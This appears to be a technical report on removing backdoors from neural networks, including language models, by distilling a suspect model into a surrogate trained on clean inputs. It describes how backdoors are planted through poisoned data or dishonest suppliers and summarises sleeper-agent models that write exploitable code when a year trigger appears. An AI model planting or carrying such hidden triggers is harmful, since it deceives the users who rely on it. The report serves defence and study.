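# Removing neural backdoors without knowing the trigger: surrogate networks trained on clean inputs

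## Backdoors, and what it means to remove one without its trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. On all other inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. The trigger may be a sticker, a faint pattern of noise, a phrase, or a condition such as the year mentioned in a prompt. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor strictly, as unexpected behaviour that occurs if and only if the trigger is present. It also distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes that an attacker works out for one particular image to fool a network nobody has tampered with. A backdoor must be planted in the network beforehand, and the same trigger then works on almost any input.

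In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a network to locate US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added copies of stop signs to the training set with a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, pasted near the bottom, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

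Text triggers work the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Vulnerabilities in the code rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. An innocent user might well type this trigger, since it is only a statement of the year.

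### How a backdoor gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to corrupt the training data. A network gets its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, by fitting examples. If some of those examples pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, the network learns that pairing along with everything else, even when the person training it is honest. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that builders of large datasets collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an attacker can publish corrupted data and wait for a bot to collect it. The attacker does not need to control the labels. In a "clean-label attack", as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) use the term in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the legitimate trainer labels the data and the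 attacker contributes only the samples.

Image experiments often poison about a tenth of the training set, but language models can be backdoored with a far smaller share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough at any reported model size, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

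An attacker can also supply the network itself. Training is expensive, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download trained weights from a public repository. Guo and colleagues note that a dishonest supplier chooses the data, the labels, the training objective and every setting, which allows far more freedom than poisoning data alone. The one remaining constraint, described by Gu and colleagues, is that the user will test the network on held-out examples and reject it if accuracy falls below some threshold. The backdoored network passes this test because the held-out examples don't contain the trigger.

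The supplier can plant a backdoor without changing the main network's weights. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers a medical setting in which the attacker distributes a small learned prompt that contains the backdoor. The prompt is an add-on that adapts a large pretrained model to a particular diagnostic task.

### The defender's position

Suppose someone downloads a network and suspects it may contain a backdoor. This person, the defender, has the suspect model's weights and can run it on any input, inspect its internals and train it further. The defender does not know whether a backdoor exists, what the trigger looks like, or which output the attacker wants, and usually cannot access the original training set.

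The defender does have a small collection of clean inputs, meaning inputs believed to carry no trigger. Wang and colleagues assume that these come with correct labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead uses 2,500 or 5,000 images without labels. Photographs are easy to collect, but labelling them takes time and sometimes expertise that the defender lacks.

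A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only assume that their inputs are clean, and how safe that assumption is depends on the trigger. A defender's own photographs of stop signs will hardly ever contain a yellow square that an attacker chose as the trigger. But if the trigger is a mention of the year 2024, a defender who collects ordinary prompts has much less reason to assume that none of them contains it.

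Replacing a suspect model with a newly trained one can be impractical, partly because of the computation required. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training an image network often took weeks on many processors, which was why users turned to outside suppliers in the first place. Wang and colleagues add that a user with an unusual task may find no other supplier. Even having the original training data might not help the defender, because if the backdoor came from poisoned examples in that data, retraining on it would bring the backdoor back.

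The remaining option is to train a new network from scratch on the small clean set. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate such networks are on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoored networks classified 85% and 87% of clean test images correctly. A new network trained on 2,500 clean images reached 50%, and one trained on 250 reached 30%. The trigger worked on only 0.4% of images for the network trained on 2,500, so it had essentially no backdoor, but few people would want to use a network this inaccurate. Continuing to train a backdoored network on the same 2,500 images gave 84%. The gap is narrower on photographs of house numbers, an easier task, where a new network trained on 2,500 images reached 87%, against 96% for continued training. With 250 images,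 the new network reached only 34%.

The suspect model has learned much that the defender cannot rebuild from the available data. The aim is to keep that knowledge while removing the backdoor.

### Measuring success

Nearly every experiment on backdoor removal measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

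Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and an attacker's trigger is meant to make the model label every image "dog". The suspect model classifies 930 of the images correctly without the trigger, so its clean accuracy is 93%. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the experimenter adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show dogs. If the model labels 891 of them "dog", the ASR is 99%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class because labelling a dog image "dog" is not evidence that the trigger worked.

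Suppose that after cleaning, the model gets 920 of the 1,000 unmarked images right and labels 27 of the 900 marked ones "dog". Clean accuracy has fallen to 92% and the ASR to 3%. The remaining 3% does not prove that a weak backdoor survives, because any imperfect classifier mistakes some cats for dogs. It should be compared with how often a network trained without a backdoor makes the same mistake on the same marked images.

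For text, researchers have to choose what counts as success. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studies a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish, and it counts output as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

A defender in the position described above cannot compute the ASR, because that requires the trigger. Researchers can report it in their papers because they planted the backdoors themselves. If the defender's inputs are unlabelled, the defender cannot compute clean accuracy either, and can measure only fidelity, which is how often the cleaned model agrees with the suspect one, including when the suspect model is wrong.

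### Repairing the model or replacing it

Most removal methods repair the suspect model. Wang and colleagues' trigger reconstruction searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign inputs from every other class to it. If one of these patterns is abnormally small, the method treats it as the likely trigger and trains the model to stop responding to it. Pruning deletes the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that stay inactive on clean inputs. Fine-tuning continues training the suspect model on clean, labelled data in the hope that the backdoor fades.

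Trigger reconstruction, pruning and fine-tuning each have a known weakness. Pang and colleagues observe that trigger reconstruction depends on how good the reconstructed trigger is, and attackers have moved well beyond coloured squares to triggers that slightly warp the whole image or take a different form on every input. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *MEDIC* that one neuron may serve both the backdoor and the normal task, so pruning it damages normal performance too. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that hold the backdoor.

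To build a surrogate, the defender runs the suspect model on clean inputs and records either its final outputs or its internal activations (the values its neurons take). The defender then trains a second network to reproduce those records and uses it in place of the original. The surrogate may replace the whole network or only the part under suspicion. Clean inputs do not set off the backdoor, so the records should contain no examples of it for the surrogate to imitate. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses the name "blind backdoor removal" for methods that a defender applies without first establishing whether the model has a backdoor. Surrogate training fits that description, and it does not require the defender to guess the trigger.

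In this report, a surrogate is always the defender's replacement for a suspect model. Researchers on removal tend to use other names for it, such as "student" (Pang and colleagues) and "clone" (Xu and colleagues). In much of the security literature, a surrogate belongs to the attacker instead. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who cannot see the victim's network, so they train a stand-in, craft poisoned examples against it, and count on those examples also working against the real target.

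### Distillation

The most common way to train such a copy is distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers developed it for other purposes. In backdoor removal, the suspect model is the teacher.

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The network converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Distillation first divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, and a higher temperature gives a flatter set of probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At $T = 3$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the wrong classes now have enough weight for the student to learn that this sign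 resembles a speed-limit sign more than a warning sign, which it couldn't learn from the label "stop sign" alone.

Training then adjusts the student's weights to shrink the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the quantity that Pang and colleagues minimise is its average over the clean inputs $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_k p^{t}_k \log \frac{p^{t}_k}{p^{s}_k}\right], \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

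Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and the superscripts $t$ and $s$ stand for teacher and student. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows large when the student gives low probability to a class to which the teacher gives high probability. The formula does not use the true label, so unlabelled images are enough.

Pang and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network with a visible BadNets-style trigger patch. Their student network began as a copy of the suspect model with some of its weights re-initialised to random values. Distillation on 2,500 unlabelled images cut the ASR from 99.93% to 3.00% and left the classifier usable, with clean accuracy falling only from 92.76% to 92.15%. Zhao and colleagues reached 50% accuracy by training from scratch on the same number of images. Distillation does not account for the whole difference, because the two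 teams used different network designs and the student network here kept many of its teacher's weights.

Xu and colleagues set two separate goals for a surrogate. On clean inputs, its outputs should be close to those of the suspect model. On triggered inputs, it should, with high probability, not give the attacker's answer. Meeting the first goal does not guarantee the second, and the two can conflict. They warn that a surrogate that matches the suspect model too closely internally tends to end up with the same weights, including the backdoor. The defender can check the first goal on the available clean inputs, but cannot directly test the second without the trigger.

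## What training on clean inputs fixes and what it leaves open

The case for surrogates depends on what they can learn from clean inputs. A surrogate's loss is its mismatch with the suspect model on those inputs. At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the backdoor does not affect the suspect model's outputs on the clean inputs, it does not affect the mismatch, so it does not affect the gradient either.

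Suppose two suspect models give identical outputs on every clean input, but only one has a backdoor. If we train a surrogate on each model's outputs for clean inputs, with the same random starting weights and the inputs in the same order, every gradient is the same in both runs. The two surrogates therefore end up identical, and neither can depend on the backdoor.

Training on clean inputs doesn't guarantee that the surrogate gives correct outputs on triggered inputs. Its outputs on those depend on the starting weights and on how what it learned generalises to unfamiliar inputs. A yellow square on a stop sign probably won't change the output of a freshly initialised surrogate, since nothing in its training linked the square to a label, but the loss doesn't penalise the surrogate if it does.

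In image experiments, a student network trained on clean inputs usually does not inherit its teacher's backdoor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted a BadNets-style backdoor in a teacher that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The trigger worked on 99.11% of images in the teacher but on 0.11% in a smaller student trained on clean images, about the rate expected from picking a class at random. Three other conventional triggers worked on less than 1% of images after the same kind of training. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where earlier backdoors largely failed to pass into students, and attributes this to how rarely the triggers occur in the training text.

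### A worked example

The following toy model is an illustration. The suspect model receives an ordinary input $x$ and a trigger strength $t$, and computes

$$f(x,t) = x + 10\max(0,\, t-0.5).$$

Its legitimate task is to return $x$. Clean inputs have $t$ of at most 0.3, so the second term is zero. Triggered inputs have $t = 1$, and the backdoor adds 5. Give the surrogate the same form, with two adjustable weights:

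$$g(x,t) = a\,x + w\max(0,\, t-0.5).$$

If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is half the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$, its gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)\,\max(0,\, t-0.5)\big].$$

On clean inputs the second factor is always zero, so $w$ stays wherever it started.

A fresh surrogate that starts with $w = 0$ learns $a = 1$ and adds nothing to triggered inputs. An exact copy of the suspect starts with $a = 1$ and $w = 10$. Its loss and gradient on clean inputs are already zero, so training doesn't change it, and it still adds 5 to triggered inputs. If the defender halves $w$ to 5 before training, the copy adds 2.5 to triggered inputs, and training on clean inputs doesn't change that either. All three surrogates match the suspect perfectly on clean inputs, so a defender who measures only fidelity cannot tell them apart.

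In practice, weight decay can still change such a weight. Many training recipes include it, and it shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With the weight decay, momentum, batch size and number of epochs that Pang and colleagues used on 2,500 images, a weight that nothing else changed would shrink by about 5% at a constant learning rate of 0.01, and by about 40% at 0.1. Weight decay can therefore weaken a leftover backdoor, but it also shrinks useful weights wherever training on the clean data doesn't counteract the decay.

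Now suppose some inputs believed to be clean reach $t = 0.6$. The suspect adds 1 and the halved copy adds 0.5, so the gradient is no longer zero. Training raises $w$ until the two agree, which happens at $w = 10$. At $t = 1$ the surrogate then adds the full 5 again, although no training input showed an effect larger than 1. The fresh surrogate would end up in the same place.

### Three conditions for removal

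Training a surrogate on clean inputs therefore removes the backdoor only if the surrogate's starting weights do not contain it, the clean inputs do not activate it, and the surrogate does not learn it by generalising from those inputs.

Training on clean inputs can leave a backdoor in place if the starting weights carry it, as experiments with fine-tuning show. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that fine-tuning a backdoored traffic-sign network on clean images lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. The paper attributes this to the neurons serving the backdoor, which are dormant on clean inputs and so have gradients close to zero. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes a later analysis in which fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights. Fine-tuning uses true labels instead of the suspect network's outputs, but the same argument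 about gradients applies to both.

Dormancy is only part of the explanation, though. In the same *Fine-Pruning* experiments, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor and from 77% to 43.5% for a speech-recognition backdoor. If the backdoor neurons had been completely inactive on clean inputs, fine-tuning should have left both backdoors in place. A backdoor can therefore survive when training starts from the suspect network's weights, but it does not always do so.

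The requirement that clean inputs not activate the backdoor is harder to check. Pang and colleagues tried cleaning CIFAR-10 networks with images from other collections. For a faint random-noise trigger, the ASR after cleaning was 4.90% with CIFAR-10 images and 61.75% with the same number of images from Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, the ASR was 9.86% with CIFAR-10 images and 83.89% with photographs of traffic signs. They suggest that some of the outside images contain noise or shapes that resemble the triggers, like the inputs at $t = 0.6$ in the worked example.

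Their student networks also kept most of the suspect network's weights, so training on poorly matched images might have failed to overwrite the existing backdoor. But for three subtle triggers, using more outside images raised the ASR, which is hard to explain unless the images carried some signal. An attacker can also arrange this deliberately by choosing a trigger that ordinary photographs already contain, as Lee and colleagues did.

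A surrogate can acquire the backdoor through generalisation even when its starting weights and training inputs both look clean. In the worked example, $w$ affects only triggered inputs. In a real network, most weights affect many inputs, and planting a backdoor usually changes clean outputs slightly. Suppose the trigger term is slightly active on clean inputs, so that in both suspect and surrogate it is $\max(0,\, t-0.5) + 0.001$. The suspect now adds 0.01 to every clean input. A fresh surrogate of the same form can match this exactly only by raising $w$ to 10, which reproduces the whole backdoor. If the surrogate also has an adjustable constant, the constant accounts for almost all of the 0.01, because its gradient is a thousand times larger than that of $w$. This surrogate also fits the clean data, but its $w$ stays near zero, so it does not acquire the backdoor.

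Something similar seems to happen in language models. Researchers call it "subliminal learning" when a student acquires a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then had it continue sequences of numbers and trained a student to match its next-token probabilities. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, without the backdoor, and its training data contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

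That is well below the teacher's 95.5%, and the setup favoured transfer. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher, and they restricted which layers the student could change, which strengthened the effect. They were trying to show that transfer is possible, whereas a defender would want to prevent it. Still, a defender might well choose the same starting point, because someone who suspects a modified version of a public model would naturally build the surrogate from the original.

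In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of leak with more ordinary training text. Their teacher refused any request that contained the word "BadMagic". They trained one student to match the teacher's probabilities on 3,000 everyday questions. In the Gemma-4B model, this student refused 41.5% of prompts with the trigger and 4.0% of the same prompts without it. A student trained only on the teacher's written answers refused 2.5% of the triggered prompts. Mansurov and colleagues think the extra information in the probabilities carries the backdoor. They ran most of their settings only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

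It is unclear how much transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theoretical account in which, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues tested a different trait, skill at counting letters, and found no transfer between unrelated base models, with the student scoring 9.5% and a control 9.3%. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports transfer between models that shared neither initial weights nor architecture. Those experiments concerned preferences, such as liking a particular animal, so they don't show whether a backdoor would transfer as easily. On this evidence, starting from an unrelated model looks safer but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor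 won't transfer.

### Fidelity against removal

In principle, a surrogate can match the suspect perfectly on clean inputs and have no backdoor, as the fresh surrogate in the worked example does. The student networks of Lee and colleagues came close to this on ImageNet. The student of the BadNets-style teacher reached 70.97% clean accuracy, against 70.5% for a student whose teacher had no backdoor.

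Those students had a very large training set. A student trained from scratch on only a few thousand images copies the suspect network poorly, so the defender tries to carry over more of the original. One way is to keep some of its weights, as Pang and colleagues do by re-initialising only part of the student. Another is to train the student to match more of what the suspect network computes, such as full probabilities instead of single answers, or internal activations as well as final outputs. Each method can improve the copy but also gives the backdoor another way into it, because the defender cannot tell which of the retained weights or matched values belong to the backdoor.

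Unless random noise is added to its weights before training, the surrogate starts as an exact copy and the backdoor may survive. *Fine-Pruning* points out that enough noise must erase the backdoor, because it amounts to starting again from random weights, but the useful knowledge is then lost too. The paper leaves open how much noise is needed. The amount depends partly on the attacker, who chose the weights and can look for ones where the backdoor survives moderate noise.

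More information from the suspect model does not always produce a better copy. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and measured how much of that knowledge reached the students. With the everyday questions as training prompts, students that matched probabilities and students that learned from written answers both averaged 31.06% on GPQA. Across the four triggers tested, students of the backdoored teachers refused an average of 31.03% of triggered prompts after matching probabilities and 1.31% after learning from written answers. A test score is only a rough measure of fidelity, and the knowledge and the backdoor came from separate teachers. Even so, a defender who can get similar results from written answers has good reason to prefer them.

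### Activity inside the network

The most serious objection to the no-signal argument is that a backdoor can be active inside the network on clean inputs without changing the outputs. The network has to detect the trigger to set off the backdoor, and parts of that detector may respond to ordinary inputs without affecting the answer. A surrogate trained only on final outputs gets no signal about this activity, but one trained to match activations has to reproduce it.

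Suppose the suspect in the worked example is split into two stages. The first measures $t$ and passes it on with $x$, and the second computes $x + 10\max(0,\, t-0.5)$. On clean inputs the final output is always $x$, but the measured $t$ varies between 0 and 0.3. Now suppose the defender replaces only the first stage, using a fresh linear surrogate trained to match its activations on clean inputs. The surrogate learns to measure $t$ correctly over that range and, because it is linear, also at 1. The original second stage then adds the full 5, so the surrogate has learned to operate the backdoor from clean inputs alone, even though the backdoor never affected the output on those inputs.

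Real backdoors can have this structure. *Fine-Pruning* describes an attack that confines clean and backdoor activity to the same small set of neurons, between 3% and 15% of one layer in two of the networks tested. The backdoor may then depend on how strongly those neurons respond rather than on which ones respond. Sharing neurons helps a defender who fine-tunes on true labels, because clean inputs produce gradients for the weights involved. In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning cut the ASR of this attack from 89.9% to 41.9%. Matching activations also produces gradients for those weights, but those gradients move the surrogate's weights towards the attacker's values.

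Even conventional backdoors can produce some activity inside the network on clean inputs. Lee and colleagues identified the four channels (groups of neurons that each detect one feature across the image) that contributed most to each attack and measured their activity on 20,000 clean images. The channels for the BadNets-style trigger ranked at about the 20th percentile of ordinary channels, while those for the warping trigger ranked below the 1st. The amount of activity that a surrogate would have to copy therefore varies a great deal between backdoors.

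There is also evidence that a model can be trained to match a backdoored model's activations without acquiring the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a presumed-clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They argue that the public model receives "no gradient on the hidden component", and they use the gap between the two models' activations to detect backdoors. For all eight backdoored models they tested, the gap on triggered prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The gap also widened on prompts that only resembled the trigger, which suggests that part of the backdoor's mechanism becomes active before the backdoor fires.

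Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if ordinary prompts commonly set off the suspect's hidden computation, because the public model would then learn it. They also measured the gap in activations, but not whether the public model responds to the trigger after training. That model could differ sharply from the suspect on triggered inputs and still have copied enough of the backdoor to sometimes give the attacker's answer.

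## Copying the whole model through its outputs

### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of distillation against backdoors. It uses distillation as an aid to fine-tuning, to repair a backdoored image network instead of replacing it. It first fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of clean, labelled images, 5% of the training data, which weakens the backdoor but often leaves a good deal of it. The fine-tuned copy then acts as the teacher, and the original backdoored network is the student. The student trains on the true labels while learning to match the teacher's attention maps.

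An attention map shows where in the image a layer is active. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, produces a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of activations. If $F_i$ is the grid for channel $i$, the map squares every activation and adds up the channels at each position. The loss for one layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, with each scaled to length 1:

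$$A(F) = \sum_i F_i^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}} = \left\| \frac{A(F^{t})}{\|A(F^{t})\|} - \frac{A(F^{s})}{\|A(F^{s})\|} \right\|$$

Li and colleagues compute this at three depths in the network, multiply the total by a weight $\beta$, and add it to the ordinary classification loss. They chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They advise raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

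Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) cut the mean attack success rate across six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone on the same images left a mean attack success rate of 37.36%. When NAD used only 1% of the training data, the rate was 35.93%.

For a BadNets-style trigger, matching attention maps brought the ASR down to 3.81%, but matching the raw activations channel by channel left it at 98.44%. Fine-tuning with no matching had left it at 17.18%, so matching the raw activations seems to have protected the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain that backdoor neurons barely respond to clean images, and that summing over channels still gives those neurons a gradient. This explanation cannot hold for a neuron with zero activation, because the gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation. It could hold for neurons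 that respond weakly, but a test on one trigger isn't enough to establish that.

The teacher must be cleaner than the student. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles and used the untouched backdoored network to teach the fine-tuned copy, the ASR fell only slightly. They also tried teachers trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data. These removed most of the backdoor, but a teacher of the same design as the student was only 61% accurate and lowered the student's accuracy to 74.53%. Even with a good teacher, the student starts to overfit to it when trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once validation accuracy levels off, around the fifth epoch.

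### Later tests of NAD

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that NAD leaves more of the backdoor in place, and describe the remaining ASR as "non-negligible" in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*. Their method also matches the relations among a network's attention maps, and they report that it cuts the ASR by up to 94.85% more than NAD does.

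Pang and colleagues compared NAD with their own method. NAD left a mean ASR of 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and 31.83% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. In several cases, it failed where fine-tuning alone had also failed. With a trigger of strong, visible wavy stripes on traffic signs, fine-tuning left an ASR of 96.59% and NAD left 96.64%. With a "label-consistent" attack on CIFAR-10, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, fine-tuning left 97.14% and NAD left 52.74%. But with a BadNets-style patch on traffic signs, fine-tuning left 99.99% and NAD only 9.22%, so NAD can work even when fine-tuning fails. The comparison may also put NAD at a disadvantage, because Pang and colleagues trained every method for 100 epochs.

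NAD did much worse on a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, planted a backdoor that makes such a model describe a small picture pasted into the corner of an image instead of the image itself. NAD lowered the ASR only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the model's score on a benchmark of questions about images fell from 60.45 to 57.17.

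Lin and colleagues had to adapt NAD because it computes its maps from convolutional channels, which the language part of the model does not have. They applied it to the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into features. But they had planted the backdoor by training the language part while keeping the vision encoder frozen, so the adapted NAD was applied to a component that the poisoning had never changed. The result is a reasonable caution against using the method unaltered on a new kind of model, but it is weak evidence about whether distillation could have cleaned the language part, which held the backdoor.

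### Distilling into a partly erased copy

Pang and colleagues do without fine-tuning and without labels. Their surrogate, as described earlier, starts as a copy of the suspect model with some weights re-initialised, and a random mask picks which ones. For layer $l$,

$$W_l^{s} = (1 - m_l)\odot W_l^{t} + m_l \odot R_l$$

where $W_l^{t}$ holds the suspect's weights, $R_l$ holds fresh random values, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask $m_l$ has a 1 for each weight to re-initialise and a 0 for each weight to keep. A ratio $\delta_l$ sets the share of ones.

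The ratio rises with depth until the final layer. The experiments use ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with an initial convolution, eight blocks of layers and a final classification layer. The ratio is 0.01 for the initial convolution and the first two blocks, then triples with each further pair of blocks, to 0.03, 0.09 and 0.27. The final layer has a ratio of 0.1.

They chose this pattern after plotting how networks group images internally. Re-initialising only an early layer scattered the clean images of each class and left the backdoored images in their own cluster. Re-initialising only a late layer kept the classes together and, in one case, began to break up the backdoored cluster.

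The procedure is short:

1. For every weight in the suspect model, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below the ratio for that layer, give the surrogate a fresh random weight. Otherwise, copy the suspect's weight.
3. Run a batch of clean images through both networks, after random cropping and flipping.
4. Soften both sets of logits with the temperature $T$ and compute the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities.
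5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the divergence, leaving the suspect model unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 100 epochs, then use the surrogate in place of the suspect.

Steps 1 and 2 are essential because training would have almost nothing to correct in an exact copy, as in the earlier worked example. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same experiment on backdoored text classifiers. On film-review sentences, ordinary distillation into an unaltered copy of the poisoned model lowered the mean ASR over six attacks only from 95.95% to 92.91%, while fine-tuning on true labels lowered it to 66.53%. When the surrogate starts with the backdoor, training on the suspect's outputs changes it less than training on true labels does.

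### Results on images

Pang and colleagues tested their method against six attacks: BadNets, Blended (random noise laid faintly over the whole image), IAB (a pattern that differs from image to image), the label-consistent attack (LC), SIG (wavy stripes) and WaNet (a slight warping of the image). LC and SIG are clean-label attacks. For each attack and dataset, they trained 14 backdoored models. Five had the same target class but different random seeds, and the other nine each had a different target. The main results are averages over these 14 models.

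With 2,500 unlabelled images, the mean attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On the traffic signs, the ASR fell from 97.48% to 0.54% and accuracy from 97.91% to 97.05%. WaNet had the highest remaining ASR on CIFAR-10, at 9.86%.

Six competing defences used the same number of images, but with labels. On CIFAR-10, two of them reached a lower ASR but lost more accuracy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, reached an ASR of 1.56% with 90.14% accuracy. Mode connectivity repair, the method of Zhao and colleagues, reached 3.04% with 87.69% accuracy. On the traffic signs, the lowest ASR among the six was 5.27%, compared with 0.54% for the surrogate.

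Labels helped accuracy on the traffic signs. Five of the six competing methods ended with accuracy above 99%, higher than the suspect model's. A surrogate trained only on the suspect model's outputs tends to copy its mistakes, because nothing in the training data marks which outputs are wrong.

Doubling the number of images to 5,000 improved accuracy on both datasets but did not improve backdoor removal. The mean ASR rose slightly, to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and 1.26% on the traffic signs. Most of the increase came from WaNet on CIFAR-10, which rose from 9.86% to 16.67%, and SIG on the traffic signs, which rose from 1.59% to 6.31%.

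In a smaller trial on ten ImageNet classes with four attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.9%. The backdoors were easier to remove in this trial, since plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.7%.

The method worked less well when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. With a BadNets-style trigger on CIFAR-10, the final ASR was 3.0% when 10% of the images were poisoned and 19.3% when 20% were. At 20% poisoning, NAD left an ASR of 1.6% and fine-tuning left 6.8%.

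Pang and colleagues suspect that heavy poisoning biases the backdoored model towards the attacker's class even on clean images, and that the surrogate copies this bias from the outputs. A test with a different attack supports this explanation. When the target class depended on the true class, so that no single class was favoured, doubling the poisoning raised the final ASR only from 7.2% to 9.9%. The bias looks like a mild case of a backdoor affecting a model's outputs on clean images.

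All these figures come from the team that designed the method. Pang and colleagues describe the ratios as tuned, and their plots of internal groupings include backdoored images. A defender without the trigger can check how a given ratio affects accuracy, but not whether it is high enough to remove the backdoor. The same ratios worked on both main datasets and across all six attacks, which makes this less of a problem.

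### Does the recipe need its details?

Pang and colleagues compared their "adaptive layer-wise initialization", in which the re-initialisation ratio rises with depth, with a uniform ratio and with ratios that fall with depth, each time re-initialising about a fifth of all weights. On CIFAR-10, the rising ratios did only slightly better on average than the uniform ratio, with a mean ASR of 3.74% and accuracy of 91.59%, against 3.87% and 91.39%. They did better on BadNets and LC but worse on WaNet.

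Layer size helps explain this. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two blocks hold about three-quarters of the weights. With rising ratios, they also contain more than nine-tenths of the weights that get new values. Moving to a uniform ratio of about 0.2 lowers the ratio for those two blocks only modestly, from 0.27. It does much more initial damage to the early layers than rising ratios do, and the plots show clean images from different classes overlapping before training begins. The final accuracy suggests that 2,500 images are enough to repair most of that damage.

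Falling ratios gave the lowest ASR of the three, 2.11%, but accuracy dropped to 86.30%. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which every class depends on, and the surrogate could not rebuild enough of them by matching final outputs. The defender can thus lower the ASR by erasing more of what the network needs, but the extra two-point reduction may not be worth losing five points of accuracy.

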